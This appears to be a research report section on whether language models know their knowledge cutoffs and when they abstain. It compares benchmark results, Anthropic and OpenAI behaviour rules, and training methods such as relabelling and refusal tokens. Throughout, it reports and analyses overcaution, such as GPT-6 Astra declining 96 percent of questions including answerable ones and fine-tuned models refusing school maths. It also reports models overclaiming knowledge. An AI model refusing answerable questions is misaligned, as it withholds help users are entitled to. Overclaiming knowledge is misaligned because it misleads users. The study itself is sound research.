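Two controls keep models from scoring well by always answering that nothing changed. For 47 percent of the numerical facts, repeating last month's value would give the right choice, so the researchers exclude these facts from the knowledge score. The Federal Reserve's rate stayed unchanged in 78 percent of months, so they calculate accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months, then average the three. A model that always picks "unchanged" then scores one third. The controlled set has 1,340 facts, on which random guessing would score about 27 percent.

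| Model | Right on controlled facts | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the controlled facts correctly and claimed to know 38 percent of all 2,226 facts, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The results for separate periods imply that it claimed to know about 45 percent of the controlled facts. Allowing for lucky guesses, it recognised about 67 percent of them, so the gap is smaller but still large.

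GPT-5 judged the end of its knowledge very well. Its accuracy and how often it claimed to know a fact both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. It denied knowing any of the 231 controlled facts from after that quarter, and its accuracy on them was 33 percent, not much better than chance. It was worse at judging its knowledge of earlier facts. It denied knowing 46 percent of the 1,109 controlled facts inside its measured knowledge window, but answered 75 percent of those correctly. Its overall accuracy of 61 percent on facts it denied knowing combines these two groups.

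If GPT-5 guessed correctly at its later rate of 33 percent whenever it did not recognise an answer, it would have recognised about 63 percent of the earlier facts that it denied knowing, or 29 of every 100 facts in the window. GPT-5's claims were still informative, but less so than the table suggests. Among facts from the same period, it was 18 percentage points more accurate on those it claimed to know than on those it denied knowing, compared with 39 points for GPT-4o.

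Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell towards chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. It claimed to know 53 percent of the macroeconomic figures and got 32 percent right. Qwen3.5-9B claimed to know far more than it did throughout. An assistant built on either model would need to abstain more often, and training that made GPT-5 more likely to answer could make these models worse.

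How long Llama overclaims depends on the test. Pęzik and colleagues found the same model's drops in February and September 2023, up to two years later than in FinDendro, probably because their questions concern widely reported events while FinDendro's require exact figures. Llama's claims ended at about the right time when measured against news events, but almost two years too late when measured against monthly statistics.

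When the prompt told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76 to 75 percent. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B behaved similarly. The prompt asked the models to answer from an earlier point in time, so the drop does not mean that the date confused them. But a developer cannot take "I do not know the outcome" as evidence that the model lacks the information.

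### From denied knowledge to unhelpful abstention

Several features of FinDendro weaken the inference that GPT-5 withholds many useful answers. That inference rests on the rule in the previous section, by which answers that are right 75 percent of the time are worth giving at any penalty below 3.

Most importantly, recognising a value is easier than producing it. A model that knows only that US inflation was about 3 percent in mid-2023 may well pick 3.0 from the list. It would still be honest in saying that it doesn't know the exact value, and without a list it might answer 3.1. The test doesn't let the model say that it knows the value approximately. The best reply to a user would be a hedged one, such as "about 3 percent".

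The models in this test also did not abstain. Even a choice that began with "I do not know this value" included a guess, so it was a hedged answer. The user loses that information only if the assistant withholds the guess. Qian and colleagues note that models may behave differently when they can describe their uncertainty in their own words.

The gap between what models get right and what they claim to know also varies by subject. GPT-5 was right on 59 percent of share prices but claimed to know only 5 percent, and GPT-4o was right on 33 percent and claimed to know none. A careful person would rarely claim to remember a price to the nearest cent. The four larger models' claims came much closer to their accuracy on the Federal Reserve's decisions, which are widely reported and have three possible outcomes. The name of a finance minister is probably more like these decisions than like a share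 price, so the gap may be smaller for office-holders, though FinDendro does not include any questions about them.

### Evidence from current models

GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models might judge their knowledge better. Li and colleagues ran a more direct test on five models from 2026, using 1,800 financial questions about January to September 2026. Models first had to choose one of four answers. The researchers then added an "IDK" ("I don't know") option and told models to use it only when they had too little information to choose. Comparing the two sets of responses is a version of the forced-answer test in which models actually abstain.

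| Model | Right when it had to choose | Declined when allowed | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model abstaining on questions it could answer. It scored 53.8 percent with four choices per question, which implies that it recognised about 38 percent of the answers if it guessed at random on the rest. It answered only 3.6 percent of the questions when it could abstain. Some of its abstentions were right, because a third of the questions concern months after its measured boundary of June 2026, but those months cannot account for an abstention rate of 96 percent.

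Astra's caution is better than answering every question if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.1 points and declining loses none. For the other four models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.4 and 0.6 points. Answering everything is therefore a poor remedy for caution at most penalties. Astra would gain by answering more of the questions it recognises, provided that it can tell them apart from those where it would be guessing. The few answers it gave were nearly all correct, which suggests that it can do this to some extent but doesn't show how reliably it could do so across more questions.

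These questions have the same limits as FinDendro. They are multiple choice, they concern finance, and half ask about market movements, where being asked for exact values may make any model cautious. No comparable figures exist here for elections, office-holders or product releases.

Other tests show that many models still answer when they should not. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) put 3,000 questions to 14 models in August 2026, with search and step-by-step reasoning disabled. A quarter of the questions concerned events after the models' cutoffs, and the models answered 4.8 percent of these correctly without hedging. The rest concerned invented entities, obscure facts and values missing from a document. Over the whole set, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged 86 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 28 percent. Human checks of a sample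 showed that the automatic scoring missed many cautious replies, so the true rates of abstaining or hedging are probably higher, but the differences between models largely remained.

A high rate of caution on this test may reflect good judgement or indiscriminate abstention. Şenol and colleagues ruled out indiscriminate abstention on the document questions by restoring the missing values, after which the models answered correctly 99.2 percent of the time. But the test has no matching set of answerable questions about events shortly before each model's cutoff, where a cautious model is most likely to decline a question it could answer.

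## What developers' written rules say about unconfirmed recent events

Given the option to decline, GPT-6 Astra declined almost every financial question about 2026, including many it could answer. This may be because developers instruct their models to decline such questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models using published general documents on how the models should behave, and Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its chat apps. Almost none of these rules would require an assistant to withhold the finance minister's name. They usually call for an answer with its uncertainty stated, though some call for so many warnings that a model could give the warnings and leave out the answer.

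### General principles

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (22 January 2026 version) says Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is. Claude should also share relevant information unless other considerations outweigh this. Anthropic treats the risks of excessive caution, such as adding needless caveats, as just as real as the risks of harm or dishonesty.

For the minister question, these principles favour giving A's name and the January date, and mentioning that country C was due to vote in April, which helps the user judge whether A is still in office. Openly declining can be honest because it misleads nobody, but under the constitution the lost information still counts against declining.

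The constitution generally puts ethics, which includes honesty, ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict. A model that has doubts can be both honest and helpful by answering and giving the date of its information, so this priority is not a reason to stay silent. A conflict is more likely over an election held after the model's training cutoff, where naming a winner would be a guess. Even then, Claude could honestly report who led the last polls it knows about.

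OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more specific. The 27 October 2025 edition ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, a model should mention its uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does.

This order doesn't determine how sure a model must be before it answers, because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than the next. Suppose a hedged right answer earns 0.8 points and no answer earns 0. If a hedged wrong answer loses 2 points, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 71 percent. If it loses 6 points, the threshold is 88 percent. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's order, but if there is an 83 percent chance that A is still minister, the model should name A under the first set and abstain under the second.

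It is also unclear where a dated answer belongs in the ranking. If B replaced A as minister in May, "As of January 2026 it was A" is true but does not name the current minister. A lenient grader might count it as a hedged right answer, which ranks above abstaining, while a strict grader might count it as a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below. A model trained by strict graders would learn to abstain in cases where the rule in the second section favours giving the dated answer.

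Companies that build on OpenAI's models can change how cautious the models are. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain of command OpenAI wants its models to follow, which includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the type of rule that developers and users can override most easily. A news company could therefore tell the model to state only what it can confirm, and the model would be following the rules if it declined to name A. The company's users would probably not see the instruction that led the model to decline.

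Another guideline in that edition is that the model should state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. This would help with the question about Alabama "in June", where the user left out the year. The model could say it was assuming June 2024, answer for that month, and let the user correct it.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI now relies more on the model's judgement in cases its instructions don't cover. A model that applied these values to the minister question would have good reason to give the name and the date, since the user wants a name and honesty only requires the model to be clear about how old the information is. The five-step ranking comes from the 2025 edition,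 so it is weaker evidence about models trained after the change.

### Elections and the first cutoff rules

Anthropic's system prompts contain more detailed instructions about the knowledge cutoff than the constitution and the Model Spec, which cover all of a model's behaviour. The early prompts were short. In the Claude Opus 3 prompt dated 12 July 2024, Anthropic told the model to answer questions about events before and after August 2023 as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would if talking to someone in the present.

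This instruction does not call for abstention. A well-informed person from August 2023 would know who was finance minister then and would realise that time had passed. Asked about a later election, they could describe the candidates and the polls. But the instruction did not require Claude to mention its cutoff when relevant, only allowed it to, so a model could comply and still give an old name with no date.

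Anthropic added this wording after testing how Claude handled questions about elections. *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes outside experts asking questions that ordinary voters might ask, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts and how a resident of Cape Town can register to vote. An earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration and voting requirements because it had no internet access. Anthropic identified about ten remedies and published results for two of them: having Claude mention its knowledge cutoff and having it refer people to authoritative sources.

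To measure the first, Anthropic used a language model to write more than 700 questions about running elections in the European Union. A manual check of 64 found that 89 percent were relevant. Anthropic then compared Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus without its system prompt, and Claude 3 Opus with it. It reported a 47.2 percent improvement in how well the model mentioned its knowledge cutoff where appropriate. The comparison between the two versions of Opus is more useful because only the system prompt differed.

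The second remedy changed the model itself through fine-tuning. Anthropic rewarded Claude for referring people to authoritative sources when they asked relevant questions, and reported a 10.4 percent improvement in how often it did so. But this result comes from comparing Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, which are different generations of model, so other changes may have contributed to the increase.

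Neither figure measures how often Claude withheld an answer it could have given. The reply "My knowledge ends in August 2023, so please check with your election authority" would count as a success on both measures even if Claude knew the right answer, so a model can improve on both by answering less. Anthropic's evaluation also covered accuracy, but the two improvements it reported concern caveats and referrals.

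For voting rules, this may have been a good trade-off. Someone who misses a registration deadline because of an outdated answer cannot vote, and an election authority's website is an easy alternative. This reasoning is weaker for most other questions, yet Anthropic put the cutoff wording in a system prompt that applied to every conversation in its apps, and described that wording as useful for time-sensitive questions "about elections or otherwise". According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of overall use for most of the year and just over 1 percent in the weeks before the US election.

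A third, more targeted measure was a banner that the app displayed when Anthropic's software detected a time-sensitive question about voting. It offered to redirect US users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting resource, and EU users to instructions from the European Parliament. The banner did not replace Claude's answer or affect conversations about other subjects.

Claude could not give the date of France's snap election in the summer of 2024 because its training data ended that April, before the election was called. Anthropic responded by stating the cutoff more clearly in the system prompt and the election banner. It believes this helped users understand the model's limits, but it published only example replies, not measurements. Answering from the April data would have been risky, because a user who asked when France would next elect its parliament might have got the date of the next scheduled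 election, which was correct in April, and missed the vote a few weeks away.

In an early prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5, which had a July 2024 cutoff, Anthropic also told Claude not to answer with certainty about events after its cutoff, and never to claim or imply that such events were rumours, unverified or inaccurate. The same prompt limited caveats to one sentence per response. Claude therefore had to admit that it did not know without casting doubt on the user's information or filling the reply with warnings.

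### The April 2026 prompt, clause by clause

By 2026, the instructions had grown longer. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains three versions of one model's prompt, dated 16 April, 30 October and 9 November. The model's reliable cutoff is the end of January 2026, which matches the minister example. The table shows how the main clauses of the April version apply to the minister question when the search tool is off.

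| Instruction | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|
| Answer as a highly informed person in January 2026 would | "In January 2026 it was A." |
| For current officials, give the latest information and say that it may be outdated | "It was A, but this may have changed." |
| State any doubt about recalled information unless "absolutely certain" | "I'm not completely sure that it was A." |
| Avoid agreeing with or denying claims about later events | If the user says that B took over: "I can't verify that from memory." |
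| Direct the person to web search | "You can turn on web search to check." |

The second instruction matters most for this question because it explicitly covers current officials and tells Claude to respond with the information it has. Replying "I can't confirm who the finance minister is" would therefore break the rules. A short reply can follow most of the clauses, for example, "As of January 2026, the finance minister was A. Someone else may hold the post now, and you can turn on web search to check."

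The prompt is consistent with the scoring rule on the window question. Without search, Claude should say it cannot know about last week's releases and suggest turning search on.

The clause on agreeing and denying protects users from false corrections and false confirmations. If B has just taken office and the user mentions it, Claude should neither insist that A is still minister nor accept a claim that might be false. Claude can still help the user prepare questions for an interview with B by working from the user's account without vouching for it. But a model that applies the clause too broadly might refuse to discuss B at all, or repeatedly interrupt the conversation to say that it cannot verify B's appointment.

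This clause causes more trouble when a model's training data includes events after its reliable cutoff. In the February 2026 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic set the reliable cutoff at the beginning of August 2025 and told Claude to avoid agreeing with or denying claims about later events. But the model's training data continued for another five months. If a user mentioned a well-reported event from October 2025, Claude might recognise the event and still have to say it could not verify the claim.

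A later prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5, which is older than the Sonnet 4.6 prompt, dealt with this problem better. In it, Anthropic instructed Claude to answer questions about events very close to the cutoff, such as the election of Donald Trump in November 2024, and to add that its information might be limited. Anthropic reserved the reply that Claude could not know for events that could have occurred after the cutoff. The cutoff instructions for Sonnet 4.6 have no such middle category, although tests show that models' knowledge often tapers off over several months.

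### More doubt than calibration requires

The "absolutely certain" clause calls for more doubt than calibration does. A calibrated model can state a fact plainly when it has a 98 percent chance of being right, but the April prompt, taken literally, would have Claude express doubt about that fact too. Almost nothing a language model recalls is absolutely certain, so the warning would appear on nearly every answer.

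Such a warning doesn't help the user tell good answers from bad ones if every answer carries it. Suppose the model in the second section's 100-question example attaches a warning only to the 60 answers it is less than 90 percent sure of. About 63 percent of those are right, compared with 98 percent of the other 40, so the user knows which answers to check. If all 100 answers carry a warning, about 77 percent of them are right, and the user can't tell from the warning which ones to check.

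The clause asks Claude to hedge rather than abstain, but it could still lead to abstention indirectly. Claude has to say that its information may be outdated, that developments may have occurred since the cutoff, that it is not absolutely certain, and that the user should search. Three sentences of the April instructions direct the user to web search. A model might treat so much emphasis on doubt as a sign that the answer is unwanted, especially when it must also keep the reply short.

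The prompt partly guards against this. Elsewhere in the April version, Anthropic asks Claude to state caveats briefly and spend most of the response on the main answer. It also tells Claude not to mention the cutoff unless it is relevant. If Claude follows these instructions, the reply will still contain A's name.

### Instructions to try first

The April prompt also contains rules that discourage unhelpful abstention. When a request leaves minor details open, Anthropic wants Claude to make a reasonable attempt instead of asking about them first. Claude should use any tool that could supply missing information before asking the user to look it up. It should search again if the first results are off target, and use what it finds to answer.

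These rules and the cutoff rules are compatible if search is on in some conversations and off in others. Users of Claude's apps can turn web search on and off, and *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists web search and page fetching among the model's tools. Claude should look up the minister if search is on, and otherwise give A's name and the date, then mention that the user can turn search on. If Claude followed the cutoff rules while search was on, it would tell users to look up something it could have looked up itself.

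The wording could lead to this mistake. In the April version, Claude avoids agreeing with or denying claims about later events "since, if the search tool is not turned on, it can't verify these claims". The reason applies only when search is off, but the instruction itself has no such condition, so a model might follow it even when search is on. Researchers have separately tested how often models search when they should.

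The prompt also has a rule that limits premature refusals. Some of Claude's tools do not appear in its initial list, and it has to find them with a tool called "tool_search". Claude may say that it lacks access to something only after this search finds no matching tool. Replying "I don't have access to current news" without searching first would break the rule.

### How the wording changed during 2026

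Anthropic had already replaced "absolutely certain" with "certain" in a prompt dated 28 May 2026, and it kept the new wording in the October and November prompts for Opus 4.7. Most people would say they are certain of a claim that is 98 percent likely to be true, so the revised clause is closer to calibration, but it still gives no threshold.

Anthropic also softened other parts of the instructions. Claude no longer has to "explicitly" tell the person that it cannot know about later events or "clearly" state that things may have changed, though it should still say both. The whole block shrank from about 250 words to about 140. The cut may have been mainly to save space, because the substance is much the same. Claude should still give its latest information about officeholders, and three sentences still direct users to web search.

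The revision also removed some of the instructions that pushed Claude to act. The November version for Opus 4.7 no longer contains the instructions to make a reasonable attempt and to use tools before asking the user to do the lookup. Instead, Anthropic tells Claude to search freely for hidden tools, and to do so before assuming that something is unavailable. For example, if a user asks whether "my team" won last night, Claude should first find out which team the user means, then get the score. The November prompt for Opus 5 has neither set of instructions.

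Both November prompts include a general rule that "Claude defaults to helping". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs Claude to decline a request only when helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm. Naming a finance minister creates no such risk. But the rule's examples are requests that are edgy, hypothetical, playful or uncomfortable, which suggests that Anthropic was thinking of refusals on safety grounds. Answering "I don't know" may not count as declining a request in this sense.

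Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, goes further towards separating hedging from abstention. If Claude states a figure, name or fact it cannot verify, it should say so. If it has no real basis for one, it should say that it does not know instead of guessing. A June prompt with otherwise similar rules on the cutoff lacks these instructions, as does the November prompt for Opus 5.

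The distinction is useful because it depends on how much evidence Claude has. Claude should name A, since it has a good basis for saying that A was minister in January, but it should abstain from listing last week's model releases unless it can search, since it has no basis for such a list. The first part is still broader than calibration requires. Claude cannot verify any name it recalls without search, so a literal reading would require a warning even when it names the capital of France.

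### Exceptions for particular facts

Anthropic can write an explicit rule when it wants Claude to withhold an answer, as it did in the October and November prompts for children's over-the-counter medicines. The rule applies when the user says the medicine is for a child, unless the user is a healthcare professional asking for work. If Claude cannot search or cannot find the product's label, it should not give a dose from memory and should refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic's stated reason is that even a small error can cause real harm to infants and toddlers.

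The ban on recalled doses fits the scoring rule in the second section. If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, Claude should answer only when it is more than 99 percent sure. A parent can usually find the label within minutes, so abstaining does little harm. Under the same prompts, Claude is supposed to give its latest information about officeholders, so Anthropic evidently did not intend the general cutoff rules to stop Claude from answering, as the ban on recalled doses does.

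The November prompt for Opus 5 also contains an exception under which Claude should confirm two events from after the model's cutoff if asked about them. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic put these dates in the prompt and told Claude not to deny the suspension. It also told Claude to look for newer information if it can search, because the situation may have changed since Anthropic wrote the notice.

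When a developer supplies a recent fact in the system prompt, Claude can answer a question it would otherwise have to decline. The answer is in effect tied to a date, since Claude takes into account that the notice may be out of date. But a system prompt can't list every recent event, such as the appointment of each new finance minister, so developers can include only a few, usually those they expect many users to ask about.

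### From wording to behaviour

Readers can use these texts to judge whether a reply follows the rules, but not to establish why a model gave it. For instance, Anthropic's prompts did not contribute to GPT-6 Astra's abstentions, and they do not apply to Claude when other companies use it through the API. If Claude declines as often through the API as it does in Anthropic's apps, something other than these prompts must be the cause.

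The published prompts are also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule that no longer appeared in its published prompt. Claude replied that further blocks follow the core prompt for whichever tools are on, including guidelines on web search and citations. This is a model's own account of its instructions, but it would explain how Claude could describe the missing rule. Anthropic may therefore not publish the instructions that matter most when search is on.

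A model's behaviour can also shape its rules, since developers often write a rule because a model has already made the mistake it forbids. Anthropic added the cutoff line after Claude gave outdated voting information to the experts who were testing it, and the ban on calling recent events rumours probably followed replies that called them that. A prompt with many warnings about the cutoff could be a response to overconfident answers, and the model might remain overconfident despite the warnings.

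Because the three prompts for Opus 4.7 apply to the same model, a researcher could measure the effect of their wording by using the API to ask the same time-sensitive questions under the April version, the November version and a prompt giving only the date and the cutoff. Further runs could change one clause at a time, for example by replacing "absolutely certain" with "certain". Anthropic's 2024 comparison of Claude 3 Opus with and without its system prompt had a similar design but counted mentions of the cutoff. A new test would need to count right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and denials separately.

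The constitution and the Model Spec are harder to test, because outsiders cannot remove them from a model's training. OpenAI notes in its account of the Spec that some of the Spec's commitments concern training intent, which cannot be measured directly from behaviour. The experiment on prompts would still narrow the possible causes. If Opus 4.7 were given a prompt containing only the date and kept declining questions it could answer, the cause would have to be its training.

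## How training rewards admitting uncertainty, and how it can overshoot

People seldom publish a question followed by "I don't know", so a model sees few examples of that reply in pre-training. Developers teach the reply afterwards, either by showing the model examples or by rewarding it for admitting uncertainty. With either method, the model has to learn to tell questions it cannot answer from very similar ones it can. Small faults in the examples or rewards can lead it to decline both.

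### Training on written principles

Anthropic developed constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a written list of principles. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) divides the method into two stages. In the supervised stage, the model drafts a reply, criticises it in light of a principle and revises it, and the developer then trains the model to write the revised version directly. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model tries out replies and an algorithm makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. The rewards come from a model that has learned which replies fit the principles better.

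Either stage could make the assistant abstain more often. Under a principle about honesty, the critic might object that "The finance minister is A" doesn't account for the eight months since the cutoff. The revision could help the user by adding the January date, or it could unhelpfully drop the name. If the judging model consistently preferred the version without the name, reinforcement learning would train the assistant to leave such names out.

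Constitutional training can make a model evasive. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a model trained with a broad principle about the good of humanity performed best after about 250 steps, then became "somewhat evasive". A second version, whose reward model had also learned from examples of helpfulness, did not become evasive. The researchers suspect that the first version did because its reward model lacked this data.

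The wording of the principles matters too. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on a standard constitution with one trained on principles gathered from the public. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model refused to answer, while the public model explained at length why the landing was real. Yet the public model more often said it would not answer political questions. Both experiments concern sensitive or contested subjects, so they are only indirect evidence about questions such as who holds an office.

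Training can also change what a refusal contains. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about principles before replying. When these models refused, they gave reasons and offered alternatives more often than models that received the principles only in a prompt.

### Relabelling wrong answers

A more direct method is to train the model on examples of "I don't know". In R-Tuning, an early version from 2024, the model answers each training question once. The developer keeps the right answers, replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the mixture.

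The method reduces wrong answers but also removes many right ones. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 45 to 29 percent. On Natural Questions, which the relabelled data did not cover, accuracy fell from 25 to 16 percent.

The habit of declining can spread well beyond the training questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a lenient form of relabelling, which changed a question's target answer to "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The tuned model declined 91 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and solved 2 percent, down from 83 percent before tuning. Relabelling was not the only cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also reduced the share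 solved, to 16 percent, though that model gave wrong answers rather than declining.

Zhu and colleagues trace the excess refusals to two conflicts in the training data. One, the static conflict, arises when two questions have similar internal representations in the model but opposite labels. In their example, the model correctly names the city of Chicago O'Hare airport but gets the city of Chicago Rockford airport wrong. It is then trained to answer the first question and decline the second, but because its representations of the two are almost the same, it may end up declining both. They found many such pairs even when they counted only those with a similarity above 0.97 out of a maximum of 1.

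A dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay fixed. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that the model had but did not use. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well, it also improved on 69 percent of the questions where it had assigned the correct choice a probability below 50 percent. An "I don't know" label on those questions would have been out of date before training ended.

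Their remedy, CRaFT, chooses the training examples more carefully:

1. The model answers each open-ended question ten times. The share of right answers gives its correctness, and the similarity between the ten answers gives its certainty.
2. A copy of the model goes through a short "rehearsal" on the questions with the highest correctness and certainty, then answers all the questions again.
3. The developer discards any question that the original model mostly got wrong unless the copy did worse on it. This removes labels that would soon be out of date.
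4. From the wrong answers that remain, the developer relabels those with the lowest certainty. From the right ones, the developer keeps those with the highest certainty, which leaves fewer lookalikes with opposite labels.
5. The original model trains on the result.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training used questions from the same source as the first two tests, and Natural Questions was new to the model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

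| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| MMLU | Relabelling by correctness | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |
| TriviaQA | None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Relabelling by correctness | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |
| Natural Questions | None | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% |
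| Natural Questions | Relabelling by correctness | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% |
| Natural Questions | CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% |

CRaFT is meant to reduce excessive refusal, but on MMLU and TriviaQA it declined more questions than plain relabelling and got fewer right. It still did better on the score Zhu and colleagues designed, which is the share of right answers minus *c* times the share of wrong ones. They set *c* to the untrained model's ratio of right to wrong answers, about 2 on both tests. With that setting, CRaFT scored 34.0 on MMLU against 20.4 for plain relabelling, and 21.5 against 18.8 on TriviaQA. Plain relabelling scores higher on both tests if *c* is below about 0.8. On Natural Questions, CRaFT scored only 0.4, while an untrained model told to say "I don't know" when unsure scored 5.0.

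All the training sets contained four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer, which probably encouraged abstention whatever the selection method. On a time-sensitive question, if the answer key names B, the current finance minister, a model that remembers A is marked wrong and trained to say "I don't know". "As of January 2026 it was A" would have been true, but relabelling doesn't allow for dated answers. The questions "Who was finance minister in 2024?" and "Who is finance minister?" may also create a static conflict.

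### Measuring caution before and after training

*Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang, Chern and colleagues, proposes two measures to check whether a trained model declines the right questions. Both compare the model's replies before and after training.

- **Prudence** starts from the questions that the model did not answer correctly either before or after training. It is the share of these that the trained model declines.
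- **Over-conservativeness** starts from the questions that the model answered correctly before training. It is the share of these that the trained model declines.

A good result is high prudence and low over-conservativeness. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100 percent minus over-conservativeness. Models that always decline and models that never decline both score 50 percent.

Researchers sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions, then used the questions to train three versions of Llama-2-Chat-13B. They trained the first to say "I don't know" when all ten answers were wrong and to answer plainly otherwise. The second learned to add a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this" to its less reliable answers. The training data for the third, called Multisample, included each question ten times, with "I don't know" in place of each wrong answer, so a question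 with three right answers had seven abstentions.

| Version | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Plain relabelling | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Answers with verbal hedges | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The version trained to hedge was nearly as accurate as the untrained model, and it declined most of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Compared with plain relabelling, it scored 11 points higher on prudence and less than one point higher on over-conservativeness. Hedged examples give the model a reply for cases between knowing and not knowing, which would otherwise have to be labelled as one or the other.

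Yang and colleagues also tested 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have learned. Prudence was 80 percent for the hedging version and 34 percent for plain relabelling, so training on general trivia carried over to questions about papers published after the cutoff. On a separate set of 1,000 questions that the model very probably knew, the hedging version declined 4 percent of those it had answered correctly before. But these questions came from the model itself and were easy for it. Questions about papers from just before the cutoff would have been a harder test of whether it declined too much.

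Both measures depend on spotting phrases such as "I'm not able to". A reply like "I'm not able to confirm who holds the post now, but in January it was A" would count as an abstention for over-conservativeness. It could still count as a right answer for accuracy, because any reply that contains the correct name gets credit. Training a model to lower its over-conservativeness score might remove useful hedges along with useless refusals.

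### Adjusting refusals after training

The methods described so far set the model's level of caution during training. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) lets developers adjust it afterwards. In the training data, every refusal begins with a special marker and every ordinary reply begins with a different one. Before replying, the trained model assigns a probability to the refusal marker, and it refuses if that probability is above a threshold the developer has chosen. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without further training.

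In one of their experiments, a larger model used news articles to write 2,000 questions that were ambiguous in time or about events after the cutoff of Llama-3 8B, and 2,000 dated questions about events before it. Llama-3 8B learned to refuse the first group and answer the second. A threshold of 0.1 gave the best balance between missed and needless refusals. The rate of needless refusals stayed at about 35 percent or higher at every threshold, which the researchers link to refusals in the general chat data also used in training.

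When the researchers left out the answerable questions and mixed refusals about time into a set of ordinary instructions, 200 refusals were enough to make the model decline more TriviaQA questions. Adding one answerable question for each refusal limited this effect. In a broader experiment with about 10,000 refusals of several kinds, the model declined 32 percent of harmless questions that resembled the ones it should refuse. Adding about 1,000 answerable questions like these to the training data lowered the rate to 18 percent, and the markers lowered it further, to 13 percent.

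The labels used in training limit how well an adjustable threshold can work. In this experiment, questions that were ambiguous in time went into the refusal group. "Who is the finance minister?" contains no date, so a model trained this way may treat it as a question to refuse. Adjusting the threshold changes how often the model refuses but does not teach it to give A's name with a date.

### Rewards for "No Answer"

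Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its own attempts instead of giving it fixed examples. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied it to questions about time, using TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that change, each with a long document to consult. Some questions have no valid answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, who is the dataset's answer for 1968 to 1974.

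The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on examples of correct step-by-step reasoning by OpenAI's o1. They then had it write four replies to each question and rewarded each reply as follows:

| | Model answers | Model writes "No Answer" |
|---|---|---|
| The question has an answer | Up to 2 points | 0 |
| The question has no answer | 0 | 1 point |

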